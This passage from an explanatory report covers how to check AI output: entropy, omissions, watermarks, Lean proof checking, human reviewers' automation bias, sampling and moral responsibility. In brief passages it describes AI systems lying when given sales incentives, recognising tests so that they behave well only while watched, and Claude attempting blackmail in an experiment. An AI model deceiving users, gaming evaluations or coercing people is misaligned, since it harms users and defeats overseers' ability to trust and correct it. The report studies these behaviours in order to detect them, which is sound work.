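The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 7, 2 and 1 split as an example and treats it as evidence of hallucination. Such a split is a reason to check the answer, but the most common answer may still be right, as it is here.

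Now suppose that the chatbot answers "eight" all ten times when asked what hour the library normally closes, although it has closed at six since January. There is only one group, its share is 1, and

H = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

Ten correct answers would also give 0, so the measure can't distinguish a consistent error from a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues designed it only for the hallucinations they call "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily.

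In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong and separated the consistent errors from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four small models and two sets of questions. For the consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. This result nearly follows from the definition, since an answer that never changes has an entropy of about 0, while some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy.

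It is less clear how common consistent errors are. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, so repeated questioning may become less useful as models improve. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra failed a few questions nearly every time, which fits this pattern.

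Asking a different model is often better than asking the same one again. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly gave that answer on only 9.6%. These questions covered trivia and school science, however, and two models trained on the same old web pages could easily give the same outdated closing time.

High entropy also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that missing knowledge, poor calibration and a failure to pass information through the network can all produce it. In each case, the reviewer's next step is to look for evidence.

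### Reading from the source to the output

Every check so far starts from what the text contains, so it can't find what the text leaves out. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source and check whether each important fact appears in the text.

The share of an output's claims that are correct is its *precision*, and a model can raise its precision by writing less. Suppose the library notice contains four facts that borrowers need: the first and last days of the closure, the freedom to return loans without a fine, and the deadline for doing so. A summary that gives only the first day has a precision of 100%, but its *coverage* is 25%. The F1 score combines the two:

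F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage) = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) scored models in this way against complete lists of the facts available to them. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.805 and Grok 4.3 scored 0.858, while much smaller models trained for the task reached about 0.98. Omissions therefore seem quite easy to reduce when someone can list the required facts in advance. Most texts have no such list, so a reviewer should decide what the reader needs before reading the output, because a fluent summary makes gaps harder to notice.

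Reading the source also reveals limits that a summary has left out, such as the dose and the 26-week period in the diabetes trial. It doesn't help when the source is selective. If a text mentions the one favourable trial of the anxiety supplement and ignores four others, a reviewer has to search for trials that the text doesn't cite.

Misleading emphasis is even harder to detect, since every important fact may be present. A checker can show the output to someone who hasn't seen the source, ask what they conclude from it, and check that conclusion against the source. For benchmarks, Shi and colleagues similarly suggest pairing any test of whether a model's claims are true with a test of whether it reports all the relevant facts and whether its framing could mislead.

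### Marks of origin and account behaviour

A reviewer who suspects that a person used AI to deceive may find evidence of where the text came from in a provenance mark or a watermark. A *provenance mark* is a signed record attached to a file that shows which tool made it and sometimes what was edited later. A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself.

One way to watermark text is to use a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and have the program slightly favour one half. A detector with the key can then count the favoured tokens, which make up about half of any unwatermarked text. In an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 would be favoured, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above that and almost certainly not due to chance. In a post of 20 tokens, the same proportion would be 14 instead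 of 10, which is only 1.8 standard deviations above and could easily happen by chance.

Rewriting a text can remove its watermark, and copying the words out of a file does not copy the file's provenance record. People who run an open model on their own computers can choose not to add either. A missing watermark or provenance record is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, even where the law requires a label.

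A mark doesn't show deception either, since honest people use AI too. It is most useful for exposing a specific lie about authorship. If a site presents an article as a named reporter's eyewitness account, a strong watermark in the text is a reason to doubt that the reporter wrote it.

Account behaviour gives better evidence of a campaign, but that evidence is split between companies. The developer has the requests people made to its model, and the social network has records of when and where accounts posted. OpenAI could connect one prompt to six tweets on different accounts because it had the original output. Nobody can reliably measure how accurate these investigations are, because the number of campaigns they missed is unknown.

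### Changing the incentive

A tester can check whether an AI system is lying by changing what the system stands to gain and seeing whether its answers change. Shi and colleagues call this "incentive-sensitive evaluation".

For example, a tester could tell a shop's chatbot in 100 conversations that its goal is to sell the anxiety supplement, and in another 100 that its goal is to answer questions, keeping the customer's question and the trial results the same. Suppose the chatbot calls the evidence strong in 30 conversations in the first group and 10 in the second. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

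The result would show that the incentive affects the answer, but other explanations would still need to be ruled out. The extra instruction might have changed the answers merely by mentioning the supplement prominently. A third group of conversations, with an equally prominent mention but no sales goal, would test this. The chatbot might also have misread the trials, so the tester should ask about them neutrally, as the MASK benchmark does. Even then, the exaggeration could be a trained habit rather than a lie, as with the microwave ovens.

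A negative result is less informative, because the model may lie for an incentive that nobody thought to vary, or it may have recognised the test. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, recognised tests 16% more often than other models.

### Mathematics as the limiting case

None of these checks is good at finding faulty reasoning. Splitting a text into separate claims can hide it, because each claim may be true even though the conclusion doesn't follow. In mathematics, however, a computer can check the reasoning completely. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the steps and definitions before it.

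On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a proof checker, but Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign if someone had translated it faithfully.

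A Lean check shows whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not whether that statement is the intended one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code looks right, but its statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would pass. A misstatement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

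A reader therefore has to compare the two statements. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4, so the Lean check doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so the mistake would be the reader's if they assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper that comes with Lean code.

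The comparison can take a lot of work. Reading the computer-checked statement of the classification of finite simple groups requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. According to the post, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written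 proof is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written argument, not that the argument is wrong. The theorem doesn't depend on the paper's version of the estimate, but anyone who wants to reuse that version has to check it separately.

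### Errors and checks

The middle column of the table gives the check most likely to find each error, and the last column gives a check that a reviewer might wrongly trust to find it.

| Error | Most useful check | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear content | Settle the reading before splitting the text | Any check that silently chooses one reading |
| Misleading omission | Read from the source to the output | Comparing the output's claims with the source |
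| Misleading emphasis | Ask a fresh reader what they conclude, and check that | Checking claims one at a time |
| Contradiction of the source, or unsupported addition | Compare each claim with the source | Asking the same model again |
| Invented reference | Look for the source in a catalogue or database | Judging whether the reference looks plausible |
| Real reference that doesn't support the claim | Read the cited passage | Confirming that the source exists |
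| Outdated fact or copied mistake | Search for newer, independent evidence | Comparing with the source, or asking again |
| Guess that varies | Ask repeatedly, then search for evidence | Reading a single fluent answer |
| Faulty reasoning | Redo the reasoning, or use a proof checker and read the statement it proved | Checking each fact separately |
| Agreement with the user regardless of truth | Reword the request with a different opinion | Asking again in the same words |
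| Lie by the AI system | Change the incentive and ask neutrally about the same fact | A fact-check, which can't show the aim |
| Deliberate falsehood by a person | Fact-check the claim, then examine accounts, bylines and instructions | Detecting a watermark |

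## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Companies often defend an AI system by saying that a "human in the loop" approves or corrects its output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have tested how much protection this gives by planting errors in AI output and seeing how professionals respond.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms: people overlook problems that the machine fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. For example, a librarian might forget to announce the deadline for returns because a chatbot's summary left it out, or change the correct closing date on a poster to match the chatbot's wrong one.

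A reviewer who misses an AI error might have made the same mistake without the AI, so a missed error alone doesn't show automation bias. To show bias, researchers have to compare people who see wrong AI output with people who see no AI output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

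### Experiments with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

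The doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. These averages include three cases without errors out of six, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on those three, the first group was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the bad advice.

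However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. The gap therefore includes both the harm from the errors and the benefit of correct advice that the first group didn't get, and the trial can't separate the two.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among specialists. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, their estimate crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The study gives the rate of automation bias as about 7% (38/560), but the chance of following wrong advice must have been higher, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments.

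These experiments tested how advice affects a decision. Reviewing a finished text is a different task, and the results are worse. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures for medical text in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

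The evidence about other professions is less direct. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number has grown each year despite penalties. This shows that review often fails, but not at what rate, because some of the filers had no lawyer and the count leaves out invented citations that lawyers removed before filing. Similarly, in journalism, a retraction such as Ars Technica's shows that an error was missed, but not how many others were caught. For programmers, *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a controlled study from 2023 in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. However, the participants were writing code, not looking for planted faults.

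### What expertise, warnings and time change

Expertise helps, but experts still miss AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
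|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a deployer who looked only at those cases would not have seen how much experience helped.

Other studies of experts are more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and three more studies of such experts found only weak evidence. Crowd workers are paid by the task and have little reason to check carefully, so experiments on them probably exaggerate how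 careless professionals are. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, and even the best of them did badly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. A review screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long form for corrections would therefore discourage reviewers from correcting errors.

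A warning can help if it shows reviewers which cases to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numeric rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The case ratings may well account for most of the improvement, because they gave doctors a second opinion on each case and not just a reminder to be careful.

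Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI provided visual explanations.

The evidence on time limits is thin. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that the rate of harmful switches was about 7% with or without time pressure, but the resulting estimates seemed to be further off under time pressure. The study recorded only 38 such switches in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on the rate.

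### Which errors people miss

Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists and engineers to question an AI system about their own papers. The participants first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. The table lists some of the error types and how many participants noticed each one in their free comments and with the checklist.

| Error | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
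|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Answering a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented or altered references | 1 | 8 |

The second column seems to count only newly noticed errors, since every participant had already noticed misreadings. The figure of eight for references is uncertain because the paper's text names only five people. Either way, most participants missed invented references until a question prompted them to check. Only one noticed without prompting, by chance, after seeing errors in their own name.

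These participants knew the sources better than almost any reviewer would, which explains why they were good at noticing when a main point was missing. Several worried that a reader who had not studied the paper would not know that the AI had skipped a section. The system ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model, so its errors were probably cruder than those of current systems. The counts are of people, and they can't be converted into a share of errors caught because nobody knew how many errors the answers contained.

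Fox and colleagues' collection has better figures for omissions. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words, but a missing word often leaves a broken sentence, which is easier to notice than a missing fact.

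AI judges are much more uneven than human reviewers in which errors they catch. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI judge pairs of medical notes, one sound and one with a single error, and recorded how often the judge gave the faulty note the lower score. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. When a program already compares each claim with the source, human reviewers' time is therefore better spent looking for omissions.

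Fluent writing can hide other faults. For *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots in three rounds covering real events, everyday problems and questions about things that don't exist. Two analysts judged the same answers before studying the evaluators' scores and comments.

The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. One complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief". Gemini's answer on the rights of delayed bus passengers was 1,551 words long, while LeChat's was 386. Gemini's many references made its answer seem authoritative, and the evaluators did not always question this. They also mixed up separate criteria. For example, they marked an answer down for correctness when their comments were about its depth. When three of them rated the relevance of the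 same travel plan, one gave the lowest score, one the middle score and one the highest.

When asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected. Oliveira and colleagues present this as automation bias, but the example is debatable because an evaluator could reasonably have thought that Gemini passed the test by saying the charter did not exist.

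The study is useful for showing how people misread answers, but not for estimating how often they do. All the participants belonged to the research team. The tasks and scoring forms changed between rounds, and either could have caused a change in the evaluators' behaviour. The study also had no comparison group to show whether they would have judged human writing more strictly.

Unclear wording is the least studied of the three, and none of these experiments planted any. Eight of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' participants complained without prompting that answers were wordy, and one noticed an answer that referred to points A and B without defining them. Ambiguity is harder to notice than wordiness because a sentence with two meanings can seem clear to a reader who thinks of only one.

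People seem most likely to miss errors they have no reason to suspect. An invented reference looks like a real one, so the reviewer has to search outside the text to discover that it doesn't exist. Someone who wrote a paper can easily spot a misreading of it without looking anything up.

### Spending limited review time

Checking everything equally is rarely the best use of a reviewer's time. The value of checking a claim is roughly

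value per minute = chance that it is wrong × chance that the reviewer would notice × harm if it stands / minutes needed

Suppose a medical note gives a drug dose and the patient's occupation. The dose has a 1% chance of being wrong, an error in it would do 100 units of harm, and it takes a minute to check. The occupation has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error in it would do 1 unit of harm, and it takes half a minute to check. If the reviewer notices 80% of errors in both, checking the dose prevents 0.8 units of harm per minute on average, and checking the occupation prevents 0.08. The reviewer should therefore check the dose first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

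Deployers can most easily change the chance that reviewers notice an error. A program can look up references, which people tend not to do, and a checklist can point reviewers to the errors they usually overlook. The checklist has to be short, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues' participants found 34 questions tiring. Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, which makes them notice when they disagree with it. This won't stop them from changing a right answer to a wrong one, as the pathologists did.

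### What a sample can show

When there is too much output to review, a deployer can check a random sample. If a share p of the outputs contains an error and the errors are independent, the chance that a sample of n outputs contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs contain an error, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance requires a sample of 299, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

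By the same formula, the true error rate could be almost 3% even if a sample of 100 outputs contains no errors, because a rate of 2.95% would produce an error-free sample of that size one time in twenty. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of outputs in the sample. This gives 3% for 100 outputs and 1% for 300.

This assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a share s of the errors, p in the formula becomes p × s. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors, about as many as the doctors who checked messages to patients, would need to check 998 outputs instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If that reviewer found no errors in 100 outputs, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

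The gap between reviewers can be large. Fox and colleagues cite a study across five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, but a deployer who relied on the clinicians' figure might be underestimating the error rate several times over. One way to measure s is to plant known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.

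Hospitals already use partial review. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used AI to draft 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them for additions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. A random sample of 356 notes has a 97% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one note in a hundred. This calculation does not hold if doctors choose which notes to evaluate, since they may pick the ones that already look odd.

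### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there are none among the first 500, it is probably below 0.6%. But someone who sees the AI's choice before making their own may well miss some wrong prescriptions. If the physician would notice only half of them, these limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

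Approval can stop a wrong prescription, while a later review can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has started using the cream. A weekly sample misses most wrong prescriptions and mainly shows whether the system is getting worse. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and the physician checks 20. Each weekly sample has about an 18% chance of including an error. The physician would need 15 weeks to check 300 prescriptions, during which the system would issue about 30 wrong ones, about 27 of them outside the samples.

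That may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. It would be much harder to defend for a medicine that is dangerous in overdose.

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system is always wrong. If 2% of patients have another condition that the AI mistakes for acne, there is a 13% chance that none of them is among the first 100. The early results also become much less useful if the developer updates the model or if later patients differ from the first ones, and the physician would then have to start counting again.

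### Errors that sampling misses

Sampling works best for errors that are fairly common and that nobody is trying to hide, which include most unintentional errors and unclear wording. It also works well for omissions if the reviewer starts from the source instead of reading only the output.

Random sampling can miss deliberate falsehoods because they may be rare and aimed at particular people. If 10 of 100,000 answers contain a deliberate lie, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. A person who knows that someone reviews the first 100 outputs can put a falsehood in a later one, and an AI system that recognises when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Reviewers should therefore check answers where someone would gain from a falsehood, such as those about products the deployer sells, and follow up complaints.

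Sampling is also unsuitable for rare errors that could kill someone, even when they are unintentional. A sample can give a good estimate of how often these errors happen, but it doesn't protect patients whose cases aren't in it.

### The case against reviewing everything

Having a person review every output is an alternative to sampling, which misses many errors, but it may be expensive and may not improve the output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* cites two later trials, one from 2026, in which doctors working with AI again showed no automatic advantage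 over AI alone.

A reviewer can also make correct output wrong. Let e be the share of outputs with an error, s the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review increases the number of correct outputs only if

e × s > (1 − e) × f

Suppose an AI makes errors in 5% of its outputs and a reviewer corrects 30% of those errors. Review then introduces more errors than it removes if the reviewer spoils more than about 1.6% of the correct outputs. At an error rate of 1%, the limit falls to 0.3%, so reviewers have to be more careful as the AI becomes more accurate.

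This is a strong argument against routine approval by people who know no more than the system does, but a weaker one where the reviewer has information the system lacks. Everyone in the trials worked from a prepared written case, whereas a doctor reviewing a note about their own patient was in the room and may remember details such as a reaction to penicillin. The doctors in the trials were also solving cases with help, which is a different task from comparing a finished text with its source.

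The inequality also counts all errors equally. A reviewer who introduces two harmless errors but stops one fatal dose lowers the share of correct outputs, even though the patient is much better off. Even a deployer who wants to automate as much as possible needs some human review, because someone has to establish how often the system is wrong before anyone can decide that it needs no reviewer.

Reviewing every output therefore makes sense when an error could do serious, irreversible harm, and when the reviewer has the time and source material to check the output and the authority to reject it. Without these, the reviewer may catch few errors but still be blamed for those that get through.

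## Who is morally responsible for each kind of error

A reviewer who signs off an error is rarely the only person involved. In the earlier example, an AI-drafted note wrongly says "no known allergies". Suppose the clinic's doctor signs the note, a colleague later prescribes penicillin, and the patient becomes ill. The question "Who is responsible?" can mean several things here.

### Four senses of responsibility

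- *Causing the error* means contributing to it. The developer, the clinic and the doctor all did.
- *Having a duty to prevent it* means that it was someone's job to stop it. The clinic should have tested the system, and the doctor should have read the note before signing it.
- *Deserving blame* means having failed in such a duty without a good excuse.
- *Owing repair* means having to put things right, for example by correcting the note, apologising, paying for treatment or fixing the system.

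Someone can be responsible in one sense and not in the others. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Maybe me too'*, reports that Anthropic linked blackmail attempts by its model Claude in an experiment to online stories about evil AI, and that Elon Musk then accepted some of the blame. People who wrote such stories may have helped cause the behaviour, but it would be odd to blame a novelist for it, because most of these writers could not have known that a company would train a model on their work.

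That excuse reflects the two usual conditions for blame, knowledge and control. Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between alternatives.

### The responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, these conditions usually show who is to blame. Matthias gives the example of a candle. If it burns down a house while its owner is using it properly, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what a burning candle can do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no owner expects that.

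Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that learn. One of the examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has picked up from examples and from its surroundings, in a form that nobody can fully inspect.
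3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could therefore have foreseen or controlled this particular outcome.
4. Neither of them deserves blame for it.

In a later version, about autonomous weapons, the machine can't take the blame either, because punishing it would be pointless, so nobody deserves blame. Matthias thinks it's unrealistic to stop using such machines, so we need a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

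The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This makes the responsibility gap a matter of degree, which is easier to accept than a total gap, since someone with partial control can deserve part of the blame.

The argument only partly fits language models. As the second premise requires, nobody can simply read off what a model has learned. But Matthias was especially concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, and a language model usually stays the same between updates, so the developer can test the version that people will use.

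Matthias also considers having an expert confirm every result, but rejects this for a cancer-detection system meant for remote areas, where no expert is available. The clinic has an expert, the doctor who signs the note. The responsibility gap is most plausible when output goes straight to a reader who can't check it.

### Replies to the argument

A deployer can foresee roughly how many answers will be wrong, even if it doesn't know which ones. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the deployer should expect about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 10⁴³.

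Matthias anticipates and rejects this reply. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee anything about a particular lift, so it is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That seems right about a single output but not about the deployer's decision, because the deployer knew that some people would get wrong answers and controlled whether to release the chatbot and with what safeguards. In a footnote, Matthias similarly allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without properly describing their dangers.

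The reply doesn't fully close the gap. If a deployer has tested the system well, added every reasonable check and released something that does far more good than harm, the remaining errors may be nobody's fault, like the rare side effects of a good medicine.

**People can accept responsibility by choosing to rely on a system.** In Matthias's account, an operator who starts a machine accepts responsibility for what it does in normal operation. Similarly, a law firm that sends a letter drafted by a chatbot vouches for the letter, as it would if a trainee had drafted it. This argument is less convincing for a bank customer who can reach the bank only through its chatbot.

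It also doesn't justify shifting all responsibility to users with a notice that "AI can make mistakes". Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers responsibility to the operator because it describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. A notice that any answer might be wrong doesn't help users identify the wrong ones.

**Someone may have to cover a loss even when nobody is to blame.** Matthias says that if a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. Sometimes a particular party should pay even though it isn't at fault. If borrowers paid fines because the library's summary left out the deadline for returns, the library should refund them even if its staff took reasonable care, because it has their money and they relied on its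 website.

People who have suffered serious harm may not be satisfied with a refund. They often want someone to explain what happened and keep it from happening again. Some later philosophers therefore treat having no one who can do this as a separate gap from having no one to blame.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people often blame someone for a failure whether or not that person had much control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. The newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* mentions the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone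 absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's worry is different from Matthias's, but both can apply to the same error. Nobody may fully deserve the blame, and the nearest person may get it anyway. If a clinic knows how often reviewers overlook AI errors, gives its doctors a minute per note and then blames them for what they miss, it is using them as a crumple zone.

Responsibility for an error should depend on whether a person had the time, information and authority to stop it. Not everyone close to an error had all three. Fortune (2025) reports that a lawyer representing Anthropic in a copyright case admitted to using an incorrect citation created by Claude. The link, volume, page numbers and year were right, but the author and title were wrong. The lawyer would have found the error by opening the link and comparing the names, so it is fair to hold the lawyer responsible.

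Users may also get less credit when the output is good. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that people can deserve blame for carelessness alone but deserve credit only if they contribute effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who types one line and publishes the chatbot's article without checking it is to blame if the article is false, but has achieved little if it is excellent. The researchers expect this to lead to "achievement gaps" at work, where no worker can claim credit for good results.

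The asymmetry comes from general standards of praise and blame, and it would also apply to someone who copied a colleague's article. It is weaker for users who check carefully, because checking takes effort and skill. An employer who blames reviewers for every error they miss but gives them no credit for the ones they catch ignores that work.

### Who knew, and who could have prevented it

Knowledge and control differ between the kinds of error, so the people who deserve blame often differ too.

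| Kind of error | Who knew | Who could have prevented it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear content | The user knew what they meant, but often nobody noticed the ambiguity | Whoever publishes the text, by adding the missing detail; the developer, by training the model to ask |
| Misleading truth | Whoever had read the source | Whoever publishes the text, by checking it for omissions |
| Unintentional error | Nobody knew that this claim was false, but the developer and deployer knew that some claims would be | Whoever has the facts at hand; the deployer, where a program can do the check |
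| Indifference produced by training | The developer, if it tested for the effect | The developer, by changing what it rewards |
| Lie by the AI system | Perhaps no person | The developer, by testing for lies; the deployer, by not setting goals that reward them |
| Falsehood ordered by a person | The person who ordered it | That person; the developer, where the request is obviously dishonest |

**Unclear content.** People disagree about how much someone is at fault when their own vague question gets them a misleading answer. In the earlier tranexamic acid example, a doctor who forgets to mention the patient's tonsillectomy has left out something important. But a patient may not know which details matter, while the developer knows that models rarely respond with a clarifying question. The developer therefore has a stronger duty to make the model do so in a product for the general public than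 in one for specialists. A writer who publishes an unclear sentence usually deserves only mild blame, unless they chose it to avoid committing to a claim.

**Misleading truths.** The staff member who posted the library summary had the full notice and could have found the missing deadline in a minute. That reason for blame outweighs the defence that every sentence was true. Someone who deliberately misleads with true statements plans the listener's false conclusion, and the listener needs the same remedy as the victim of a lie. This counts against some people's view that misleading is less bad than lying because the listener draws the conclusion.

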